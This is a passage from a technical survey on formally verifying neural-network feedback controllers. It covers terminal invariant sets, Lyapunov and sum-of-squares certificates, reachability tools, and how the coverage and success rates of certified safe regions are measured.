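Up to step N, the state x_t lies in X_t, which contains no unsafe state. At step N the state is in T, and it stays there because T is invariant. T also contains no unsafe state, so all later states are safe.

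In the running example, the reach set from X₀ = [3, 3.5] still extends to 1.514 at step 6. At step 7 it is [−0.122, 0.917], which lies inside T = [−1, 1]. The network outputs −x in this interval, so the next state is 0.2x plus a disturbance of at most 0.1, and the loop maps T into [−0.3, 0.3]. If states beyond ±4 are unsafe, computing seven steps is therefore enough to prove safety for unlimited time. Checking whether a reach set was contained in earlier ones never succeeded from the same X₀.

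One-shot bounds are valid here, even though they caused false proofs in the containment test. A separate proof already covers every state in T, so the reach sets only have to show that trajectories enter T.

### The region where no neuron switches

A ReLU network is usually linear close to an equilibrium, because no neuron switches on or off until the state has moved some distance. The neurons in the running example switch at −1 and 1, so T is exactly the region where the network is linear.

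This region is not invariant in general, since the loop may rotate states out of it. But if the plant is linear too, the loop inside the region follows x⁺ = Mx, and standard methods for linear systems can find an invariant subset. Karg and Lucia show that all trajectories in such a subset converge to the equilibrium if the network outputs exactly the input that holds the equilibrium and all eigenvalues of M are smaller than 1 in magnitude.

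Trained networks rarely meet the first condition exactly. Karg and Lucia correct this without retraining. They solve a convex problem to find the smallest change to the output layer that makes the network match a chosen linear controller near the equilibrium. The hidden layers stay the same, so the neurons still switch at the same states. In their example, the terminal region covers roughly a tenth of the area of the starting polygon. If the goal is only to prove safety, engineers could also leave the network unchanged and centre T on the equilibrium it actually has.

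Karg and Lucia point out that a network without biases meets the first condition automatically. However, its first-layer neurons all switch at the origin, so every neighbourhood of the equilibrium contains points where neurons switch, and this way of finding T does not work.

An ellipsoid is a convenient shape for the invariant subset. Let V(x) = xᵀPx, with a matrix P that makes V positive everywhere except at 0. If the loop x⁺ = Mx reduces V at every step, the ellipsoid of all states with V(x) ≤ ρ is invariant, provided it lies inside the linear region. If the facets of that region are h_i · x ≤ b_i, the largest possible ρ is the smallest value of

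b_i² / (h_iᵀP⁻¹h_i)

over all facets.

The double integrator from the shrinking example shows how the choice of V affects the size of the terminal region. In the controller's linear region, where |0.125p + 0.75v| ≤ 1, each step multiplies p + 2v by 0.75 and p + 4v by 0.5. If V is the sum of the squares of these two quantities, the largest ellipse V ≤ ρ that fits in the linear region has ρ = 12.8 and an area of 20.1. Giving the second square a weight of 4 results in ρ = 32 and an area of 25.1.

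Disturbances also set a minimum size for the ellipsoid. Suppose each step multiplies √V by at most λ, and the disturbance then adds at most δ. The ellipsoid is invariant if √ρ ≥ δ/(1 − λ). If the linear region is too small for an ellipsoid of that size, engineers have to try another V or look beyond the linear region.

### Lyapunov functions and the edge of the verified domain

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step. V does not have to be quadratic, and the loop does not have to be linear. A sublevel set of V, the set of states with V(x) ≤ c, is a natural candidate for T. But a verifier usually proves this decrease only on a bounded domain D, and a trajectory can leave D while V is decreasing.

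A state can leave the region the verifier has checked even while a function V decreases. In the loop that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks its distance from the origin by 10 per cent, V = x₁² + x₂² falls by 19 per cent per step. Suppose the verifier has checked only D = [−1, 1]². The state (0.85, 0.85), where V = 1.45, moves to (0, 1.08), where V = 1.17. The new state is outside D, so the part of D where V ≤ 1.5 is not invariant. The disc where V ≤ 0.99 is invariant because it lies entirely inside D and V falls at each step.

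*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) gives a general rule for choosing the level. Enlarge D to a set D′ that contains every state the loop can reach from D in one step, and let c* be the minimum of V over the states in D′ but not in D. For any c below c*, the part of D where V < c is invariant. The successor of any state in this part lies in D′ and has V < c, so it must also lie in D, because V is at least c* at every state of D′ outside D.

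In the rotating loop, c* is 1. This rule is stricter than necessary because it excludes every state near the edge of D, including those from which the loop moves inwards. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) requires only that the successors of states in the sublevel set lie in D. This condition allows the level to rise to 1.23 in the example, even though the set then touches the edge. It also requires an extra check on where the successors lie.

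Some newer certificates do not require V to fall at every step. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) allows V to rise temporarily along a trajectory, which makes certificates easier to find. According to the paper, the certified set may then not be invariant, so it cannot serve as T without a further proof.

### Sum-of-squares certificates

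If the plant's equations are polynomials, an optimizer can search for V and the invariant set directly. A semidefinite program can find the polynomials this search needs, which are sums of squares and so can never be negative. Polynomial constraints can also describe a ReLU network exactly, since y = ReLU(a) holds precisely when y ≥ 0, y ≥ a and y(y − a) = 0.

Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, show why the search must include invariance. Their example is the unstable loop x⁺ = 2x, with V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5 on the domain |x| ≤ 0.5. V is never negative and falls at every step from this domain, yet the state diverges from zero, because V has a peak at the equilibrium instead of a minimum. Earlier versions of the method caught such cases with a second optimization that looked for a sublevel set inside the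 domain. No such set exists in this example, because every non-empty sublevel set includes the states ±2.

Detailleur and colleagues instead make the domain part of the search and require it to be invariant. The domain is the set of all states where σ(x) ≤ α, for a sum-of-squares polynomial σ and a number α. They start with a small ellipsoid from the linearized loop and alternate between two problems. The first increases α with σ fixed. The second changes σ, and so the shape of the set, while requiring the new set to contain the old one.

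They tested this on an unstable plant with two state variables and a limited input. The controller was a network with two hidden layers of five neurons, trained on 62,500 decisions of a predictive controller. No controller can bring this plant back once its second variable reaches 2 or −2, because the plant's own growth then matches or exceeds the largest input. The search ended after seven rounds. The final set is smaller than the set of states from which the predictive controller can plan, but it includes some states from which that controller cannot plan.

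The result is only as exact as the solver, which worked to a tolerance of one millionth. The polynomial as printed has tiny linear terms, so it is slightly negative at some points near the origin and is not a sum of squares. These errors are probably too small to matter here, but a strict proof would need a final check with exact or outward-rounded arithmetic.

### Learned Lyapunov functions

*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* describes an early method for learning V, from 2020, in which a learner and a verifier take turns. The learner proposes a quadratic V that decreases at all the sampled states. The verifier uses a mixed-integer program to search for a state where V does not decrease, and the learner adds any such state to its samples. The learner always chooses a V near the middle of the remaining candidates, so each counterexample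 rules out a large share of them. The search is guaranteed to end if the set of suitable functions has nonzero volume.

The two test problems, each with two state variables, were a double integrator, whose network had three layers of ten neurons, and a pendulum that can hit an elastic wall. The method found a V for each in ten rounds and 10 seconds of solver time. A more flexible V, which depends on both the current and next states, worked on larger domains but took 51 and 124 seconds.

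In later work, V itself is a neural network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli train it together with the controller and choose structures that make V positive by design, so the verifier only has to prove that V decreases. In one structure, the PLNet, V always lies between two multiples of the squared distance from the equilibrium. This prevents the sublevel sets from becoming very long and thin.

To verify V, the method divides the domain into boxes and bounds the plant on each box with α,β-CROWN. A mixed-integer program then bounds the largest change in V. Once the whole domain passes, the method adds a ring around it, verifies only the ring, and repeats until a ring fails. This can enlarge the domain without retraining.

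The experiments used a pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circular path, each with two state variables. The controllers had 177 parameters, and the networks for V had 321 to 342. The table shows the areas of the certified sublevel sets, averaged over five runs. The times include training, verification and enlargement.

| Function V | Pendulum: first area | Pendulum: enlarged area | Pendulum: time | Path: first area | Path: enlarged area | Path: time |
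|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 259 s | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 159 s | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |
| Convex network | 50 | 256 | 239 s | 8.7 | 13.0 | 107 s |
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 243 s | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 s |

The PLNet did best on the pendulum, but on the path problem the quadratic function produced the largest final area in less than half the time. A quadratic V is therefore a sensible first attempt at a terminal region. The pendulum is also an easy case, because its motor is about eight times as strong as needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

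Choosing a safe level discards much of the verified domain. The first domain for the pendulum has an area of 576, and the PLNet's sublevel set covers 23 per cent of it. Rounder sublevel sets can cover more of a square domain. In a separate test, tightening the PLNet's limits made its sublevel sets rounder and raised the area of the first one from 147 to 262.

Close to the equilibrium, V falls so little that a solver cannot distinguish the change from zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore leave a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium unverified, and their proof does not show that the state converges to the equilibrium itself. For safety, it is enough to prove separately that the loop maps this neighbourhood into the sublevel set, which should be easy because the neighbourhood lies deep inside the set.

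The 2020 method closes the gap by making the neighbourhood so small that no neuron switches inside it, which makes the loop linear there. If a quadratic V falls everywhere on the neighbourhood's edge, it also falls at every point inside except the equilibrium, because scaling the state multiplies the change in V by a positive factor and so preserves its sign. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) likewise combines a quadratic function near the origin with a neural one further out. For these randomly disturbed systems, though, the proof gives only a minimum probability that the state stays in the region and converges. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) instead verifies a single neural V on the whole domain, including near the origin.

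### When the reach sets stop shrinking

With exact reach sets and no disturbances, even a tiny terminal region T would be enough. All trajectories from a closed and bounded set of converging states enter any given sublevel set of V within some common time, a fact that *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) uses in a proof. Computed reach sets may shrink, but only towards a width of ε/(1 − L), where L is the factor by which one step scales a box and ε is the width that disturbances and relaxation errors add. If T is narrower than this, the computed sets never fit inside it.

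For example, [−0.13, 0.13] is a valid terminal region for the running example, and the exact reach sets enter it at step 11. If the tool overestimates each set by 0.01 at each end, its sets approach [−0.1375, 0.1375] and never enter the region. The larger region [−1, 1] tolerates more error, as the next table shows.

| Overshoot at each end | Step at which the sets enter [−1, 1] | Half-width of the floor near zero |
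|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.1375 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 0.1875 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | Never | 0.375 |

In the last row, T is larger than the floor, but the reach sets never get inside T. When their upper end is at 3.5, the controller can lower it by only 0.2 per step, and the overshoot raises it by the same amount.

One remedy is to enlarge T. In the running example, every interval [−r, r] with r between 0.1375 and 1 passes the one-step check even with an overshoot of 0.01. More generally, any box at least as wide as the floor passes, as long as the same L and ε apply. So if the computed boxes settle, the tool can round the last one outward and test it as a new terminal region. Verifying a much larger T takes more computation, as in the ring method, and T must not include any unsafe states.

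The predecessor method described earlier can also enlarge T by working backwards through the loop. In the running example, three rounds enlarged [−1, 1] to [−2.47, 2.47]. The exact reach sets enter this larger interval at step 4 instead of step 7, so overshoot accumulates over fewer steps.

For this purpose, the backward computation has to produce an under-approximation, a set containing only states that enter T, because an over-approximation could include states that miss it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* introduces three algorithms for computing such under-approximations for non-linear plants and combines them with forward reach sets.

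If the boxes grow instead of settling, enlarging T may not help. In the rotating loop, all trajectories from [−2, 2]² enter the disc of radius √2 within seven steps, but upright boxes become 27 per cent wider at every step. Bounding several steps jointly, as Karg and Lucia did, remedies this.

Engineers can also split the initial set. Smaller boxes have smaller relaxation errors. The theorem applies to each piece separately, so the pieces may enter T at different steps. In the running example, [3, 3.25] enters [−1, 1] at step 6 and [3.25, 3.5] at step 7. If the tool computes its sets step by step, it can discard any part that has already entered T and continue with the rest.

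Splitting does not remove the width that disturbances add. After four steps, the reach set from [3, 3.5] is 2.11 wide, and even the reach set from the single state 3.5 is 1.07 wide. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each of 12 variables twice produces almost 17 million pieces.

### How far existing tools get

Karg and Lucia's convergence proof is a complete but small example of following reach sets into a certified terminal region for a neural controller, with two state variables and six steps. They did not need the proof for safety, because their starting polygon was already invariant.

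Current reachability tools can follow much longer trajectories. The next table lists the six benchmark problems that CLIPPER certified in the tests by Akinwande and colleagues, with CORA's times for comparison.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | Inconclusive |
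| Wheeled robot | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation, first controller | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Navigation, second controller | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7 s |

These proofs cover only the listed number of steps. If a problem has a goal, at least one computed set must lie in the goal set, but the goal set need not be invariant. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also combines forward and backward analysis, but again only within a fixed horizon.

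To extend such a proof to unlimited time, engineers would have to find a safe invariant set that contains one of the computed reach sets. For cruise control, that set must not bound absolute position, as in the template of Bacci and colleagues, because the cars keep moving along the road. If a robot only passes through its goal, the goal set may contain no invariant set. The engineers would then need a controller that can also stop or hold the robot there, and T would have to be invariant under that controller.

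## How often invariants are found and how much of the safe region they cover

A method that finds an invariant set for every controller in a test may still be of little use, because the sets may be too small to include the states the machine starts from. Judging a method therefore requires both its success rate and the size of its sets, but papers measure these in different ways, so their results are hard to compare.

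### Three measures

The success rate is the share of tested controllers for which a method finds an invariant set. Its meaning depends on what the set must achieve. Bacci and colleagues, who proved 20 of 22 cruise-control agents safe, required each proof to cover a fixed set of initial states and rule out collisions. The task is much easier if any invariant set counts, because a loop that is linear and stable near its equilibrium always has a small invariant ellipsoid there.

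Coverage is the volume of the certified set divided by the volume of the largest safe invariant set. In the running example, with states beyond ±6 unsafe, the largest set is [−4.5, 4.5], so [−4, 4] covers 89 per cent of it. Coverage weights every state equally, even if the machine never starts in most of them. If the certified set already contains all the initial states, a larger one adds nothing to the safety proof.

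Engineers rarely know the largest invariant set, but they can calculate a minimum coverage by dividing the volume of the certified set by the volume of an outer bound on the largest set. In the running example, three rounds of the backward iterations gave an invariant set with a half-width of 2.47 and an outer bound with a half-width of 5.37, so the invariant set covers at least 46 per cent of the largest one. After 28 rounds, the half-widths were 4.479 and 4.509, which guarantees 99 per cent. Ye and colleagues use inner and outer boxes to measure the same gap for control-invariant sets.

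### The effect of dimension

Small differences in width become large differences in volume when a system has many state variables. If a certified set has the same shape as the true one but only 80 per cent of its width in each of six directions, it has 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, of the volume.

| State variables | Volume at 80% of the true width | Width needed for 80% of the volume |
|---|---|---|
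| 2 | 64% | 89% |
| 4 | 41% | 95% |
| 6 | 26% | 96% |
| 12 | 7% | 98% |

Comparisons between methods also need caution. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times as large as those from earlier methods. In six dimensions, a set 7.3 times as wide in every direction has about 150,000 times the volume. The ratio also does not measure how much of the true region of attraction either set covers.

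Differences in shape have a similar effect. A disc fills 79 per cent of the square around it, but a six-dimensional ball fills only 8 per cent of the box around it.

### Estimating the true region

The simplest way to estimate the size of the safe region is to simulate many starting states and count those whose trajectories stay safe. If the simulations are too short, they can count unsafe states as safe. In the running example without disturbances, a trajectory from 5.001 eventually becomes unsafe but is still below 6 after 37 steps.

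Disturbances are harder to deal with. If w is always zero, every state between −5 and 5 returns towards zero, so the simulated region is too large, and [−4, 4] appears to cover 80 per cent of it instead of 89. Simulating random disturbances hardly helps. Starting from 4.6, the worst disturbances make the loop unsafe, but uniformly random ones do so in fewer than one run in 10,000. A simulation that counts slow trajectories as failures can instead make the region too small and coverage look too high.

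Grid methods instead solve an equation for the region at a finite number of points. In *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) point out that these methods take a lot of computation, generally work only in low dimensions, and give no formal guarantee because their discretization error is unknown. They can miss a narrow unsafe channel between grid points. Cell graphs avoid this problem, but loose bounds can make their safe set far too small.

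Enumerating a network's linear pieces exactly, as Vincent and Schwager do, introduces no discretization error within the model. But a region grown backwards for 51 steps can leave out states that take longer to converge.

### Forty-five controllers trained beforehand

In October 2026, Song and colleagues tested a method for controllers that engineers cannot change, for example because a manufacturer has submitted them for certification. The method keeps the candidate set fixed and searches for coordinates in which that set is invariant.

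An invertible neural network T converts each state x into new coordinates y = T(x), and its inverse recovers x exactly. In the new coordinates, the closed loop is

y⁺ = T(F(T⁻¹(y))).

The candidate is the cube in which every coordinate of y lies between −1 and 1. If the loop maps this cube into itself, the set of original states that T sends into the cube is also invariant, because T matches each state with exactly one y. This set can be curved, even though the verifier only has to handle a cube.

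Before training, experts choose a preferred centre and width for each state variable, which set the initial scale. Training then simulates three steps from sampled points in the cube and penalizes T according to how far each trajectory strays, at its furthest, outside a slightly smaller cube with a half-width of 0.995. Using the smaller cube leaves room for loose bounds in the later proof. The sampled points come from the interior, the boundary, a gradient search for bad violations, and a store of boundary points that caused problems in earlier rounds. A second penalty keeps the centre of the set close to the experts' choice.

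Training can stop early once repeated searches find no trajectory that leaves the cube. α,β-CROWN then attempts the one-step check on the whole cube, and only this check can prove invariance.

Song and colleagues trained 45 controllers by reinforcement learning: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a cart-pole and five for a vertical take-off aircraft that moves in two dimensions. The pendulum and cart-pole controllers have 128 neurons each, and the aircraft controllers have 24. The method found an invariant set for each of the 45 controllers. The table gives each set's volume as a share of the volume of the box with the experts' preferred widths.

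| Plant | State variables | Controllers certified | Smallest set | Median set | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 of 20 | 52% | 73% | 73% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 20 of 20 | 3.7% | 39% | 150% |
| Aircraft | 6 | 5 of 5 | 0.016% | 0.023% | 0.025% |

The aircraft sets are wide in most variables but fill very little of their bounding boxes. Their median widths are between 51 and 119 per cent of the preferred widths for five of the six variables, and 18 per cent for the sixth. A box with these median widths would have 8.2 per cent of the preferred volume, but the median set has only 0.023 per cent, which is about 0.3 per cent of the box. Even dividing the largest volume in the paper by the product of the smallest widths gives only 0.7 per cent. The same ratio, calculated from medians, is about 3 per cent for the cart-pole and 51 per cent for the pendulum.

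Song and colleagues suggest that the aircraft sets may be small because they are highly non-linear. But a set with straight edges can also fill little of its bounding box. The parallelogram that the shrinking algorithm found for the double integrator fills only 10 per cent, because a mass far to one side stays in the set only if it is moving back at a suitable speed. With more variables, there can be more restrictions of this kind. To tell whether a starting state is in the set, an operator has to compute T(x), which takes one evaluation of the network, and check that it lies in the cube. Checking each variable against its range is not enough, because a state can pass all of those checks and still be outside the set.

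### What the 45 successes leave out

The size of the largest invariant set is unknown for all 45 controllers. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their size figures would be more informative if it were known, and leave calculating it to future work. The experts' box can't be used instead, because it is not necessarily invariant and some of the sets are larger than it.

The tests also specify no unsafe states, so the 45 proofs establish invariance but not safety. All 45 sets extend beyond the preferred box, so none would have proved safety if that box had been the safe region. Every pendulum set, for example, is at least 0.82 wide in the first variable, where the experts preferred 0.6. The method might still have found suitable sets with different settings, but the experiments do not test this. The plant models also contain no disturbances.

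The 20 pendulum controllers provide less evidence than 20 clearly different cases would, because the published averages imply that 19 of the 20 sets have practically the same centre, widths and volume. These controllers may behave almost identically near the upright position, or the coordinates may have needed little adjustment to fit them.

For comparison, Song and colleagues tested an earlier method that normally trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together. With the controller frozen, it found no invariant set for any of the 45. The method was not built for this task, because it relies on changing the controller when a proof fails. A Lyapunov function must also prove convergence, so if a trained network settles slightly away from the target, no Lyapunov function centred on the target exists. The comparison shows that the earlier method needs to adjust the controller, but not how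 well simpler searches would do, such as shrinking a polyhedron with directions from the linearized loop.

The new method was also faster on the pendulum and cart-pole problems. It was slower on the aircraft, partly because the earlier method failed quickly. Song and colleagues tested only five aircraft controllers because they had limited computing resources, so the evidence is most limited for the largest system. None of the systems has more than six state variables.

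### Certified regions for systems with disturbances

In work from March 2026, Serry and colleagues exactly describe the region of all states from which the system stays safe and converges to a given target set under every permitted disturbance. They then certify an estimate of that region.

They assign a cost to each step. If R_k is the set of states the system can reach after k steps, the cost at step k is

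(largest value of α in R_k) × (largest value of γ in R_k).

The function α is zero on the target set and grows with distance from it, while γ is always positive and becomes infinite at the edge of the safe region. V is the sum of these costs over all future steps, and it is finite exactly when the starting state belongs to the true region.

In the running example, with [−0.125, 0.125] as the target set, V is finite for every state between −4.5 and 4.5. At 4.5, the worst disturbance holds the state in place forever, so the cost never falls to zero and the sum is infinite. The region of attraction is therefore the largest invariant set without its two endpoints.

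To avoid infinite values, Serry and colleagues use W = 1 − e^(−V), which is below 1 inside the region and equal to 1 outside it. For any closed and bounded set X of states, W satisfies

W(X) − W(F(X)) = ξ(X)(1 − W(F(X))),

where ξ(X) is 1 − e^(−c) and c is the cost of X for a single step. A neural network learns an approximation of W from this equation and from simulations with random disturbances.

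The trained network is only approximate, so its sublevel sets still need a proof. The proof starts with a small ellipsoid already known to be safe and invariant, in which all trajectories converge to the target, and enlarges it as far as possible. α,β-CROWN then checks that all states where the network's output is low lie in the ellipsoid. For states with higher values, up to a chosen limit, it checks that the output falls by a fixed amount at every step and that the state stays safe. Trajectories from these states therefore enter the ellipsoid after finitely many steps. A further check ensures that states with low values do not jump above the limit.

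The method certified sets for four systems, each with two or three state variables, and verification under disturbances took 20 to 43 seconds. Serry and colleagues also trained networks without disturbances for three of the systems. Under disturbances, the verifier could not certify a set from these networks for two of the three systems. The networks trained with disturbances gave the largest certified sets for all three, although the enlarged ellipsoids also gave reasonable results.

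None of the four systems has a neural controller. One is a rigid rod with linear feedback, and the other three have no separate controller. The neural networks only describe the sets. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) developed a similar approach for systems without disturbances.

Serry and colleagues give no coverage percentages, although the theory describes the true region exactly. Their plots compare the certified sets with those of other methods, showing which set is larger but not how much of the true region is missing.

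### Coverage of simulated regions

*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (Malik, Tariq and Akhtar, 2026) reports coverage. Its controllers are formulas, not neural networks, and they make a vehicle follow a path by cancelling its non-linear behaviour. The formulas break down in certain states, such as when a wheeled robot stops or a quadrotor's thrust falls to zero, so the permitted region excludes states close to these.

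With these controllers, every trajectory that never leaves the permitted region converges to the path, so the region of attraction is also the largest invariant set in the permitted region. With other controllers, the region of attraction can be smaller than that set, because a trajectory may stay in the permitted region without converging.

The estimated region has two layers. The inner layer contains the states where a known quadratic function is small, and interval arithmetic verifies that it is invariant. A neural network describes the outer layer, which Malik and colleagues test only on samples. The table shows how much of the simulated region the inner layer and the full estimate cover. The values for the full estimate are averages over four training runs.

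| Problem | State variables | Verified inner layer | Full estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot on a circle | 4 | 6.4% | 72.0% |
| Wheeled robot on a sine curve | 4 | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | 0.0% | 19.1% |

The high coverage figures thus come almost entirely from unproved sets. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues drew a million random states per problem and simulated those inside the combined estimate from all four runs. For each problem, one simulated state led the vehicle out of the permitted region, so at least one of that problem's learned sets is not a safe invariant set. With high statistical confidence, such states make up at most 0.0017 per cent of the box of states under study.

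The inner layer is small for a different reason in each system. For the wheeled robot, the quadratic function's level could rise by less than 20 per cent before the set reached a forbidden state, so a better verifier would enlarge the set only slightly, and engineers would need a different shape to enlarge it further. For the quadrotor, verification stopped at about a tenth of the level at which samples first reached a forbidden state. That proof required 21 million cells and took about an hour, and the next level needed more cells than the limit allowed.

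The reference regions come from 50,000 simulated states per problem. When Malik and colleagues repeated some simulations with time steps a quarter as long, at most 0.74 per cent of the results changed, which is too little to affect the comparison. Chance in the final sample test had a larger effect, changing the quadrotor's coverage by up to seven percentage points in a single run. Malik and colleagues also chose the method's settings while watching the coverage of one of the four runs, so that run is not an independent test.

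On five benchmark problems with two or three state variables, the method covered 86.5 to 98.9 per cent of the simulated regions. These figures come from one run per problem, and no part of any set has been verified.

### What explains a high or low success rate

Harapanahalli and Coogan train the controller until a check passes, so a high success rate mainly shows that the training works. It does not predict the success rate for controllers from other sources. Song and colleagues' result is more relevant to those, because their controllers learned only from rewards and the method could not change them.

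Manual choices can also decide the outcome. For example, Bacci and colleagues' cruise-control proofs depended on a hand-made template. Song and colleagues need less manual work because experts choose one centre and one set of widths per plant and reuse them for every controller.

Results may also depend on the set where the search starts. Detailleur and colleagues criticize earlier sum-of-squares methods for having no systematic way to enlarge an initial domain, so users relied on prior knowledge, heuristics or brute force. Enlarging the domain also did not necessarily enlarge the certified set, because the methods did not search for a Lyapunov function with a large sublevel set. Two teams with the same controller and solver could therefore report certified sets of very different sizes.

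The choice of benchmarks matters because many require the controller to hold a system near one resting point, where small invariant sets usually exist. Driving a car past obstacles involves no resting point to start from. Among problems that do have one, the number of state variables also makes a large difference, as the quadrotor and aircraft results show.

Published success rates usually describe the final version of a method. Song and colleagues call their training settings "best effort" and do not report how many others they tried, so 45 out of 45 is the success rate after tuning. Serry and colleagues list the two failed verifications in their results table, which makes their comparison easier to judge.

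A failure is also easier to interpret if the method can prove that a candidate is not invariant. Zhou and Tripakis, for example, decided all 18 of their cases. By contrast, Bacci and colleagues proved 5 of 22 cruise-control agents safe under observation errors and refuted none, so the share of safe agents that they proved safe could be anywhere from 23 to 100 per cent.
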